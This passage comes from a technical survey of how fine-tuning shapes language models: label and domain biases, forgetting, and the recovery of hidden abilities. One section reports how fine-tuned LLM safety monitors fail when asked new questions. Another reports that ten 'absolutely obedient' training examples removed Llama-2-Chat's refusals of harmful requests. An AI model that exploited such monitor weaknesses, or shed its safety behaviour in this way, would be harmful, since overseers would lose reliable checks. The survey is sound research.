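Training on a single task had a similar effect. When Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned two of the models on 16 examples of each test task, RSD improved and the BiasScore got worse. This is evidence against the idea that task-specific training always makes a model favour certain labels. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the training and test labels were the same. Both measures cover only the permitted answers, so neither can detect a model that would have written "True" when the choices were A to D. Llama 2's instruction tuning also probably included some of the test tasks.

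### Labels that stand for unwritten rules

Learning a fixed label set is sometimes part of learning the task. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the prediction models from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options described in a prompt. Jev had no training on the papers' data. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had been trained on the dataset's own labels.

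Jev fell short on 34 test sets. For 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the shortfall mainly to a rule that the annotators followed but the label's name does not state. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. A classifier trained on the dataset can learn the wider meaning from examples.

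The attribution is partly a matter of judgement, since a language model drafted the causes and one author checked them. Šuppa and Kopčan also tested it by writing such rules into Jev's questions, which improved scores by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Fully optimised questions, which also included answers to other questions and often solved examples, added 14.4 points. Unwritten rules therefore matter, but stating them recovered only a small part of what labelled data can add.

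The meaning a model learns for a label on one dataset can cause errors on another, even when the permitted labels are the same. For example, a model may learn to apply "Incitement to Violence" to praise for hate groups, which is correct for its training dataset. If a new prompt uses the phrase literally and the model still applies the old rule, the learned meaning has become a label-space bias.

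## Domain bias

Domain bias is a model's tendency to choose which task to perform based on the kind of text in a prompt, regardless of the instruction. Suppose a model is trained on film reviews, and the instruction is always to say whether the review is positive. The model can get every example right by following the instruction, or by ignoring it and judging whether any film review is positive. Only the first approach still works when a user asks whether a review mentions the director.

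In domain shift, unlike domain bias, a model applies the right rule but interprets the new text less accurately. A model that judges entailment well in news stories may fail on clinical notes because it has not learned what "aphasia" means. Researchers can test for domain shift by changing the text while keeping the question, and for domain bias by changing the question while keeping the text. Much of the research on domains changes only the text, so it can show that a model does worse in a new domain but not that the model had used the old domain as a shortcut.

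### Sticking and overflowing

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Sam Martin and Fabien Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to classify text. Each prompt contained a criterion, a text, and an instruction to answer "1" if the text met the criterion and "0" if it did not. They computed the training loss only on that answer token.

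One of Martin and Roger's datasets had 50,000 synthetic conversations about computer security. In some, the user wanted help with an attack or a fraud, and in others the request was harmless. After training a model to pick out the harmful ones, they showed it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. The model had answered this question correctly before training, but now it kept answering "yes" when the conversation contained the kinds of harmful request it had seen in training. They call this failure "sticking".

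A second failure is called "overflowing". A model trained to detect cyber attacks also began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although it was still asked only about cyber attacks. These invented examples illustrate both failures.

| Conversation | Question | Correct answer | Trained model leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants to break into someone's email | Is this a cyber attack? | Yes | Yes |
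| The same conversation, with no sign of the user's nationality | Is the user French? | No | Yes (sticking) |
| A user wants to make a nerve agent | Is this a cyber attack? | No | Yes (overflowing) |

Sticking fits the definition of domain bias exactly, because the model applies the old rule to familiar text even when the question is new. Overflowing happens when the text is new but the question is familiar. All the training conversations were about computer security, so the data did not distinguish "is this harmful?" from "is this a cyber attack?".

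The overflowing result may have a simpler explanation. The full criteria that Martin and Roger print for this dataset include blocking "requests seeking to harm systems or people", which would cover a nerve agent. If they used these criteria in training, the model had some basis for learning the broader rule. They also report both failures as changes in the log-odds of "yes" against "no", without error rates, so it is unclear how often a user would get a wrong answer.

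Overflowing can affect text that has nothing to do with the training domain. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. One gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". The models recognised 98.8% of unrelated requests as not being about food before training, but only 22.6% afterwards. The training data apparently contained only meals, so training never required the models to distinguish meals from other text.

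The same models almost stopped replying in the user's language, even when the prompt told them to. The share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. But their average error on meals described in languages other than English fell from 85.6 to 59.6, so the skill had spread to the new languages along with the tendency to answer in English.

### Transfer to other kinds of text

Training on one domain also helped in another. Martin and Roger tested whether the cyber-trained model could spot dangerous actions that nobody had requested in records of AI agents doing coding tasks. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Training on the security conversations improved the AUC by 75% as much as training directly on agent records did.

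The model followed a new question about agent records but not about security conversations. Martin and Roger's explanation is that the agent records did not look enough like the training data to trigger the old rule. Less closely related training data, such as film reviews, helped less on the agent records. Film reviews did help on another test, finding unrelated maths in a model's reasoning about biology, but this was partly because the original model's scores there were very poorly calibrated.

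Adding security conversations also helped when some agent records were available for training, even at a ratio of 14 to 1. A model trained on that mixture did not simply become a detector of cyber attacks. But each kind of text still had its own question, so training on the mixture did not discourage the model from inferring the task from the text.

Rewording the classification prompt made no difference to accuracy. This is weak evidence of good generalisation, because a paraphrase would not affect a model that ignored the question either. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0" also made no difference, although the model had to read the prompt to answer in the right form. Its judgements in the two forms agreed more closely after training than before. The model could therefore adapt to new labels even though it failed to adapt to a new question, so the absence of label-space bias does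 not rule out domain bias.

### Further training on general instructions

Martin and Roger greatly reduced both failures by training the models on general instructions after the classification task. The models lost only a little accuracy on that task.

The order of training matters because a classification example has only one token that counts towards the loss, whereas a written response has thousands. One experiment combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 general instructions whose responses averaged 4,000 tokens, which gave about 270,000 response tokens for every classification token. Shuffling the two datasets together meant that the classification examples had little effect on the average loss, and much of their benefit disappeared. Training on classification first kept most of the benefit. Multiplying the loss on the classification examples by 125 also helped.

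The second stage may work because general instructions pair many kinds of text with many kinds of request, so a model has to read the request. But Martin and Roger also replaced the responses in the instruction dataset with ones written by the original Qwen3 model, to avoid teaching a new writing style. Training on these may simply have moved the model back towards its earlier behaviour. They did not try the more direct remedy of asking several different questions about the same security conversations, which would have stopped the model from inferring the question from the text.

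### Classification and writing in new domains

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned Llama-2 models on the tasks they were trained for, using text from new domains. The models trained for writing tasks did worse than the original Llama-2, while those trained for classification did not. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 6,000 examples did not close the gap on three of the four writing datasets.

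Besides the fixed answers in classification, the scoring may help explain the difference. Like Sun and Dredze, Yang and colleagues scored classification by the probabilities of the permitted labels alone, which hides answers in the wrong form. They scored generated text by its overlap with a reference text, which penalises a change of style. Their summarising model was trained on XSum, where each summary is one sentence. One of the "new domains" was CNN/DailyMail, which is also news but has longer summaries. A model that had learned to write one sentence would score badly there even if it had no difficulty with the domain.

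Some of the failures on different tasks also depended on the prompt layout. All the prompts began with the same "###" marker, and models trained on classification mostly answered writing prompts with class labels. When Yang and colleagues gave each task a different opening, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, though it still could not write questions.

Putting one or two solved examples into each training prompt made the text-generation models generalise better. On PeerRead, a dataset of scientific papers and reviews, a model trained this way beat even the original Llama-2. Training on XSum with these examples also changed the model's weights less, by an average of 0.00008 instead of 0.0001. The method did not help classification models in new domains, perhaps because they could copy a label from the examples without processing the text properly.

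### Changed labels that look like a changed domain

In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) compared the performance lost to a new domain with that lost to a new task design. The task was identifying the unstated relation between two neighbouring sentences, such as "result" (the second follows from the first) or "conjunction" (the second adds to the first). Crowd workers labelled 1,200 sentence pairs using two designs. In one, they inserted a linking phrase such as "consequently". In the other, they turned the pair into a question and answer, starting the question with words such as "What is the result of". The researchers then converted both kinds of response into the same set of labels.

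DeBERTa, a small language model, was trained mainly on several thousand other pairs labelled with linking phrases. The table shows its accuracy on labels from both designs, with and without training data from the test domain.

| Test domain | Linking phrases, domain in training | Linking phrases, domain left out | Questions, domain in training | Questions, domain left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
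| European Parliament | 52% | 47% | 34% | 33% |
| Novels | 57% | 51% | 45% | 39% |

Leaving the domain out of the training data lowered performance by 2 to 6 points on the linking-phrase labels. Switching to labels from the other design lowered it by 10 to 18 points, even when the training data included the domain. But Wikipedia supplied only 345 of the training pairs, so leaving it out was a mild test.

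The design changed how the crowd workers used the labels, but the model always read the same two sentences and chose from the same labels, so this result does not show that format bias is stronger than domain bias. In the parliamentary speeches, 36% of the relations labelled "conjunction" in the question design were labelled "result" in the linking-phrase design. Across all the domains, the two designs produced exactly the same set of labels for only 6% of the pairs, although they shared at least one label for 88%. Even a model that had learned the first design perfectly would therefore lose accuracy on the second.

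Most tests in a new domain use a different dataset, whose annotators often followed different rules, so a drop in accuracy may come from the labels, the text or both. When Yang and colleagues tested their sentiment model on Yelp reviews, for example, they had to convert ratings from 1 to 5 into "positive" and "negative" with a cut-off at 3.5. Pyatkin and colleagues could separate the effects of labels and text only because they had the same sentences labelled twice.

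### Traces of the training domain inside a model

If the training domain acts as a constant pattern, it might affect a model's internal state even when the prompt is about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it does. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

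δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning),

where h is the list of activations in the middle layer. If fine-tuning had affected only prompts from the training domain, δ should tell them nothing about that domain.

One method of reading δ converts it into the words it most resembles, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false claims about baking cakes. The other adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model generates text. With this addition, the same model wrote about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

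Minder and colleagues tested 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned invented facts, and others had learned to give bad advice or play a word-guessing game. They gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which also sent each model up to five prompts before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

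To test whether the models used δ, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their own training data. Two got better at predicting unrelated text, so δ had been somewhat harming their predictions outside the training domain. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on unrelated text, but by no more than when the researchers replaced activations along other directions.

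Minder and colleagues suggest that if every training example shares a topic, a model can lower its training loss by representing that topic all the time. A model learns to favour "True" and "False" whatever the input in the same way. Adding unrelated web text weakened the trace, even at one web text for every ten training examples. When the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training. However, the models also learned the invented facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model.

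These traces are not in themselves domain bias. The agent that could only talk to the models failed to identify what most of them were trained for, so the training domain seldom showed clearly in ordinary conversation. The researchers had to amplify δ to make it visible. The traces also depend on how narrow the training is. More realistic training for a domain left a weaker trace, and general chat training left little or none.

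*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) appears to point the other way, because it found that medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 had very similar weights to the models they came from, and that largely the same neurons were active in both. But the study measured activity on medical papers, where a medical model is supposed to behave like one, so it could not have detected a trace in unrelated text. Small changes in the weights can also have a large effect. Removing the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights lowered average accuracy on ten medical tests from 72.4% to 25.3% for the Llama model, though only from 79.3% to 78.9% for the Phi model.

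### General abilities after training on one domain

Domain-specific training can greatly reduce a model's scores on general benchmarks, but the loss depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping searches, then tested their general ability in instruction following, mathematics and coding. A learning rate of 0.000001 preserved much more of this ability than the rates of 0.000005 and 0.00002 common in earlier studies, and usually gave similar results in the target domain.

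They also derived an upper limit on the damage. If training has to reduce the loss on the domain data by Δ, the loss on general data rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Lin and colleagues likewise found that a low learning rate did not always remove the loss completely.

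On the shopping data, models trained to give only a label tolerated a higher learning rate than models trained to also write out their reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute this to bare labels containing few tokens to which the model assigns low probability, as these tokens cause the largest updates. This may be why Martin and Roger could train on 42,000 one-token answers without loss on general benchmarks.

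The learning rate can determine whether a model improves in its own domain. In *GAIN* (2026), Mistral-7B was trained on questions about medical research and tested on a different set of medical questions with four options each. It scored 51.3% before training, 55.9% after training at a learning rate of 0.0003, and 28.6%, close to guessing, after training at 0.001. Its accuracy on elementary science questions fell by 1.5 points at the lower rate and 11.5 at the higher. Both runs used the same training data, so narrow data alone cannot explain the difference. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models forget less during fine-tuning if their pre-training included a small share of the domain data, because fine-tuning then needs to change them less. Developers who specialise a model usually train it on far larger and more varied collections of text than these experiments used. *Mapping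 Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found only low to moderate forgetting after such training, with more in models specialised for mathematics.

General benchmarks are a poor test for domain bias because they contain few texts that resemble the training data, which are the texts where a model sticks to what it learned in training. Losses in individual subjects may be more informative than the average loss. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 on mathematics lowered its scores by 12.0% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but by only 0.3% in history. If unfamiliarity were the cause, history should have lost more than engineering, because it has less in common with mathematics. Questions full of quantities may resemble the maths problems closely enough to trigger the habits learned from them, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

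## Whether the lost abilities are erased or hidden

A fine-tuned model that fails an old test may have lost the knowledge it needs, or may still have it but no longer use it in its answers. The difference matters for Gu and colleagues' claim that learned habits about formats, labels and domains are to blame. Such habits can hide an ability that remains, but they do not fully explain the loss of the ability itself. Most abilities cannot be checked as easily as those in Sokoban, where the fake environment separated the two cases by showing that the models still found good moves but gave them the wrong names.

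### What a recovery experiment adds

To answer correctly, a model must both store the relevant information and use it in its output. A test score measures the two together. A model that no longer stores any capital cities scores zero on a quiz about capitals, and so does a model that still stores them all but answers every question with "True".

In a recovery experiment, researchers change the fine-tuned model or its prompt in a way that could not supply the missing knowledge, then repeat the test. If the score recovers, the knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. Some changes add so little information that a recovered score leaves almost no doubt about this. Brief retraining gives weaker evidence, because it might teach the ability from scratch.

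One safeguard is to test the model on facts absent from the retraining data. Another is to compare it with a model that never had the ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) made this comparison using models that had learned to write stories with a twist. After fine-tuning stopped them from writing twists, they relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model that had never seen a twist in pre-training.

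### Adding a constant to the missing classes

Some of the clearest evidence for hidden knowledge comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They fine-tuned it on half of the classes in each of several datasets of pictures in a different style, such as cartoons and sketches, then tested it on all the classes in the new style.

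Accuracy on the classes in the fine-tuning data rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. The classifier had almost stopped predicting the absent classes, which is a simple form of label-space bias.

The classifier gives each class c a score, s_c(x), for an image x and chooses the class with the highest score. Mai and colleagues added the same constant, γ, to the score of every absent class:

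prediction = the class c with the largest value of s_c(x) + γ · 1[c is absent],

where the last factor is 1 for absent classes and 0 for the others. The invented scores below show what a constant of 2 can and cannot repair.

| Image | Dog (trained) | Cat (trained) | Bus (absent) | Lorry (absent) | Choice before | Choice after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bus | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Dog | Bus |
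| A dog | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Dog | Dog |
| A bus, seen by a model that can no longer tell buses from lorries | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Dog | Lorry |

The constant raises "bus" and "lorry" by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. It helps in the first row only because the model still ranks "bus" above "lorry". In the third row no constant gives the right answer. A constant that is too large also causes errors. Adding 7, for example, would make the model label the dog as a bus.

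The next table shows the real results, averaged over the cartoon and sketch datasets.

| Classifier | Absent classes | Classes in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.5% | 81.3% |
| With a constant estimated from gaps between scores | 30.5% | 80.3% |
| With a constant estimated by treating some trained classes as absent | 54.0% | 60.1% |
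| With the best constant, chosen on the test data | 47.6% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all the classes instead | 69.8% | 72.4% |

All three constants raised accuracy on the absent classes above its original level, so fine-tuning had apparently made the model better at recognising them in the new style. Two further measurements support this. When Mai and colleagues let the fine-tuned model choose only among the absent classes, it was more accurate than before fine-tuning. The internal features from which the model computes its scores also separated these classes better.

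Fine-tuning preserves the ranking of the absent classes because its data contain nothing that distinguishes one from another. Training lowers all their scores and updates their weights in very similar directions. In the earlier calculation for "True" and "False", the average update likewise lowered the scores of all other answers together.

The constant is hard to choose in practice. The best one in the table is not a realistic option, because finding it requires labelled images of the absent classes. The two methods that need no such images gave very different results, and on another benchmark one of them reduced overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, slightly below the original model's. The favourable findings held across many settings of plain gradient descent, but Adam and similar optimisers, which are standard for language models, did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was low.

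Recovery is less complete in classifiers that learn one task after another. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) compared a network's activations on the same images before and after it learned later tasks. They fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and many features that had seemed to disappear became active again. Others did not, and some could not be predicted from the new activations at all. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) makes the same distinction between shallow forgetting, which a simple classifier trained on the activations can undo, and deep forgetting, in which the activations no longer separate the classes.

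### Changing only the prompt

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) rewrote prompts to language models, for instance by translating them into another language, and recovered abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. Translating a question adds no information about how to solve it, so if the model can answer the translated version, the ability must still be in the weights.

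The experiments with two prompt layouts are consistent with this. After Qwen3 was trained on mathematics in one layout, its MMLU accuracy was close to chance in that layout but far higher in the other.

Adding an instruction can have a similarly large effect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined why GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor GPT-4.1 at withholding unsolicited advice from distressed users. GPT-5's replies, graded by another model, scored 5.91 with the default prompt and 9.32 when the prompt also told it to listen and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5 evidently had the ability, but this result cannot show that training had suppressed it, because only OpenAI has the training records. An instruction also describes the wanted behaviour, so it gives the model more help than a translation does.

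### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance that occurs when a model loses "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, but keeps the knowledge itself.

One experiment used a model trained from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so that the researchers knew exactly what it had learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The model was then trained to answer questions about the same people, which required no new facts, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

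Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of that last stage. To find out whether the facts had been erased, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% after retraining, and those taken at the end still scored 96%.

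Retraining could not have taught the models the answers to the second half of the questions, because the biographies were random and one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. The scoring was also stricter than for the 10% figure, since the retrained models had to give the whole answer correctly rather than just the first token. But they were retrained on half of a very large question set, so although the result shows that the facts were still there, it doesn't show that they were easy to recover.

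In a second experiment, which needed far less data, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to be an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten refusals written by the original model, and the share returned to about 99%.

This is weaker evidence that anything had survived, even though the speed is striking. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten refusals might be enough to teach it to a model that had never had safety training. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score on this test. The comparison used for the stories with a twist would help here, because it would show how quickly a model without safety training learns to refuse.

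Zheng and colleagues traced the early collapse mostly to changes in the model's lowest layers, and they propose freezing those layers. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight different tasks in turn and saw accuracy on earlier tasks drop, sometimes to zero, and then rise again while the model was learning other tasks. Because accuracy recovered without further practice on the earlier tasks, the knowledge cannot have been erased, but they do not explain why training on new data would bring it back.

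### Why old answers disappear together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation that starts from a model small enough to analyse with equations. The model stores each fact as a key, which represents what the question is about (such as a certain person's hometown), and a value, which is the answer (such as Boston).

Questions about different people share most of their wording, so their keys are partly alike. The key of fact i is

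kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction common to all keys, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to that fact, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the keys share. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys, k_a · k_b, is close to α.

The vocabulary has 32 possible answers, divided into two halves. One set of old facts, A, uses only answers from the first half, while another, B, uses only answers from the second. The new facts used for fine-tuning also use only answers from the second half. Each set contains 128 facts.

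The model multiplies each key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a score for every answer. All modern language models include this rescaling, which is called normalisation.

**The shared push.** A training step on one new fact changes W₁, and this moves the hidden state of every other fact whose key overlaps with the new one. For an old fact a and n new facts b, the hidden state moves at the rate

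dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄.

Here δ_b is the gradient of the loss for new fact b with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. The approximation replaces every overlap with α. The right-hand side is then the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

**Why the push favours the new answers.** The new keys did not appear in the model's earlier training, so at first it spreads probability over both halves of the vocabulary when predicting their answers. Every correct answer is in the second half, so every gradient includes a shift from the first half to the second. This shared shift remains when the gradients are averaged, while the parts specific to individual answers differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel. Training on "True" and "False" first pushes a model towards those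 two words in the same way.

During the collapse, every answer in the second half gains on every answer in the first, so recall of the facts in A falls. At the lowest point, the small model recalled only 17% of them, yet for 93% it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in the first half. Like the constant of Mai and colleagues in reverse, the shared shift lowers a whole group of answers without changing their order. Recall of the facts in B, whose answers lie in the favoured half, hardly falls at this stage.

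**The withdrawal.** Because normalisation keeps the hidden state at a fixed length, a larger shared component leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Early in fine-tuning this reduces the loss, since the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. After the model has learned the new facts one by one, a large shared component interferes with them too, and training begins to remove it. If s is the size of the shared shift and σ the size of the individual part, then approximately

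ds/dt = α √d · σ(σ g_shared − s g_own) / (s² + σ²)^{3/2},

where d is the number of dimensions. The quantity g_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and g_own measures the same for the individual parts. Once the predictions have moved to the right half of the vocabulary, g_shared is close to zero, so the sign of g_own decides what happens. The shift grows while g_own is negative and shrinks once it becomes positive.

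Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α g_shared. This has no restoring term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never returned.

The withdrawal takes time because individual facts are slow to learn. A new fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the common error affects it with a weight of α. In the small model, with n = 128 and α = 0.5, the common error has 64 times the weight of the fact's own error.

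The individual parts of the keys are not perpendicular, so each new fact also moves each old one slightly in a direction of its own. Nothing reverses these small movements, so they accumulate and gradually turn old facts towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Together these steps produce a curve with three phases. The table shows recall of the facts in A for the small model and for an eight-layer transformer. The transformer learned biographies of 4,000 invented people, half of them in A, and then biographies of 500 new ones.

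| Phase | Small model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | at least 99% | 100% |
| Bottom of the collapse | 17% | 53% |
| After the recovery | 56% | 93% |
| After later erosion | 51% | 75% |

Neither model saw any of the old facts during fine-tuning. To check that the shared shift caused the collapse, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the answer scores for old facts about the same attribute and subtracted it. This raised the transformer's lowest recall from 53% to 99%. In a version of the transformer without feed-forward layers, recall fell further, to 12%. It then partly recovered, but later declined to 29% after 1,200 steps.

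The most important control changed only the answers to the new facts, which now came from the whole vocabulary. Recall of the old facts then declined slowly instead of collapsing, and the transformer still recalled 94% of them after 1,000 steps. In the small model, the hidden states for the old facts still moved together, and nearly as far as before, but the push towards one half of the vocabulary was ten times weaker. This shared movement is therefore harmless in itself, but the old facts are lost when it favours a narrow range of answers that excludes their own.

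This links hidden knowledge to label-space bias more directly than the other recovery experiments do, because the researchers varied the range of answers and kept the type of task fixed. It would also fit the collapse after entailment training, in which every new answer was one of two words. But these experiments concern facts, and translating or summarising takes more than the right answer to a single query.

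The final experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model that gave the correct answer for 87% of 422 facts about real companies, people and places. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on two kinds of new fact in separate runs. One kind paired invented people with randomly chosen real employers, cities, countries and languages. The other linked real products to their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to one of the original facts.

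They then found the largest single direction of change in each weight matrix, where the shared push should initially be concentrated. This direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing it gave the following results.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
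| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change how well the model recalled the old facts. The edit's effect therefore depended on which direction was removed, and much of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still stored.

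Without the edit, the old facts came back only slightly after training on the invented people, and not at all after training on the products. Palit and colleagues think the results differ because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, as with cars and carmakers. In their explanation, the shared direction therefore remains useful for the new facts, so training never removes it. If they are right, the regularities that help a model generalise within its new task can also keep its old knowledge hidden. However, the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the team tested no other pre-trained model.

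Recall of the old facts also rose briefly at the start of fine-tuning, from 87% to about 93%. In 47 of the 54 cases the model originally got wrong, it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but ranked a continuation that was not one of those answers higher still. Fine-tuning on plain statements of fact made it more likely to give an answer at all. A small amount of narrow training can therefore bring out knowledge the model already has, although further training then hides it.

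Palit and colleagues did not repeat, on OLMo, their control with answers from the whole vocabulary. For a model trained on real text, the link between a narrow range of answers and hidden knowledge is therefore still inferred from OLMo's resemblance to the smaller models.

### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Knowledge that is hidden early in fine-tuning may be erased later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracks both processes in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The grammar had six interchangeable ways to expand each symbol, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The data contained no new rules, so the model only had to learn to avoid the other three.

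The model quickly stopped producing some expansions. But when one of these appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted the next token correctly. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to disappear.

The learning rate affects the two processes differently. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the changes keep pointing the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions. Reaching a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Dividing the learning rate by three should delay the first process threefold and the second ninefold.

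Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates. Suppression of the missing expansions followed the first rule and loss of the underlying representations followed the second, which suggests that random drift in the weights causes the lasting damage. A low learning rate should therefore let the model learn more of the new behaviour before it loses the old knowledge. This may partly explain why low learning rates protected general abilities in domain-specific training.

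They found a similar gap with ordinary text. When they fine-tuned a model that had learned English and French on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about a hundred steps. The model recovered French immediately if they put it back into the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily if they did so later. In larger models trained to write code, they saw such a gap only in some cases.

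The result of a recovery experiment therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. The facts that Zheng and colleagues recovered had survived a long training run at a very low learning rate of 0.000005, but a longer run or a higher learning rate might have erased them.

### What it takes to get an ability back

Successful recoveries depend on knowing which abilities are missing and where to look for them. Adding a constant to the scores of absent classes requires a list of those classes and access to the model's scores. Retraining requires old data, or at least examples of the right behaviour. Removing a direction from the weights requires a copy of the original model. In OLMo, this removal also cut recall of the new facts about invented people from 90% to 40% at step 400, and it did not fully restore the old facts.

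*HyperRepair* (2026) tries to avoid some of these requirements. It trains one network to produce small add-on networks for fine-tuned models, based on the models' activations. In domains the network had not trained on, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of what fine-tuning had achieved in their own domain. This result is promising in practice, but it is poor evidence that the abilities were merely hidden, because the add-ons contain new weights shaped by earlier repairs and might replace part of what was lost.

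An ability may still be there after an attempt to recover it fails. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each. The model then solved 95.4% of test problems, but twenty further updates on short puzzles with bare answers reduced its score to 22.5%. The same updates did not harm a model that had seen 4,480 different solutions once each, so the bare answers did damage only when combined with the earlier repetition.

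The damaged model tended to stop early, with a median response of 103 tokens compared with 1,294 for the other model. Sheikh already began every response with the marker that opens a block of reasoning, and now also added "Wait" whenever the model stopped too soon. This recovered only 6.5% of the accuracy the damaged model had lost relative to the other model. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this result meant that the competence itself was gone.

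More training showed that the lost ability was hidden rather than erased. Five updates on 160 new worked solutions restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Those updates might have retaught the mathematics, so in a separate test Sheikh gave the damaged model twenty updates on reasoned answers to everyday questions, which contained almost no mathematics. This restored 97% of the lost accuracy. Some recovery was possible in principle because the training that caused the damage had changed only a small set of added weights and left the original ones untouched.

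The repair took little work, but it required someone who could retrain the model and knew that it needed reasoning examples. Sheikh concludes that for anyone who fine-tunes such a model and stops there, the reasoning is "gone in practice". A user who could change only the prompt would not have been able to fix most of the failure.

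## When narrow training helps on new tasks

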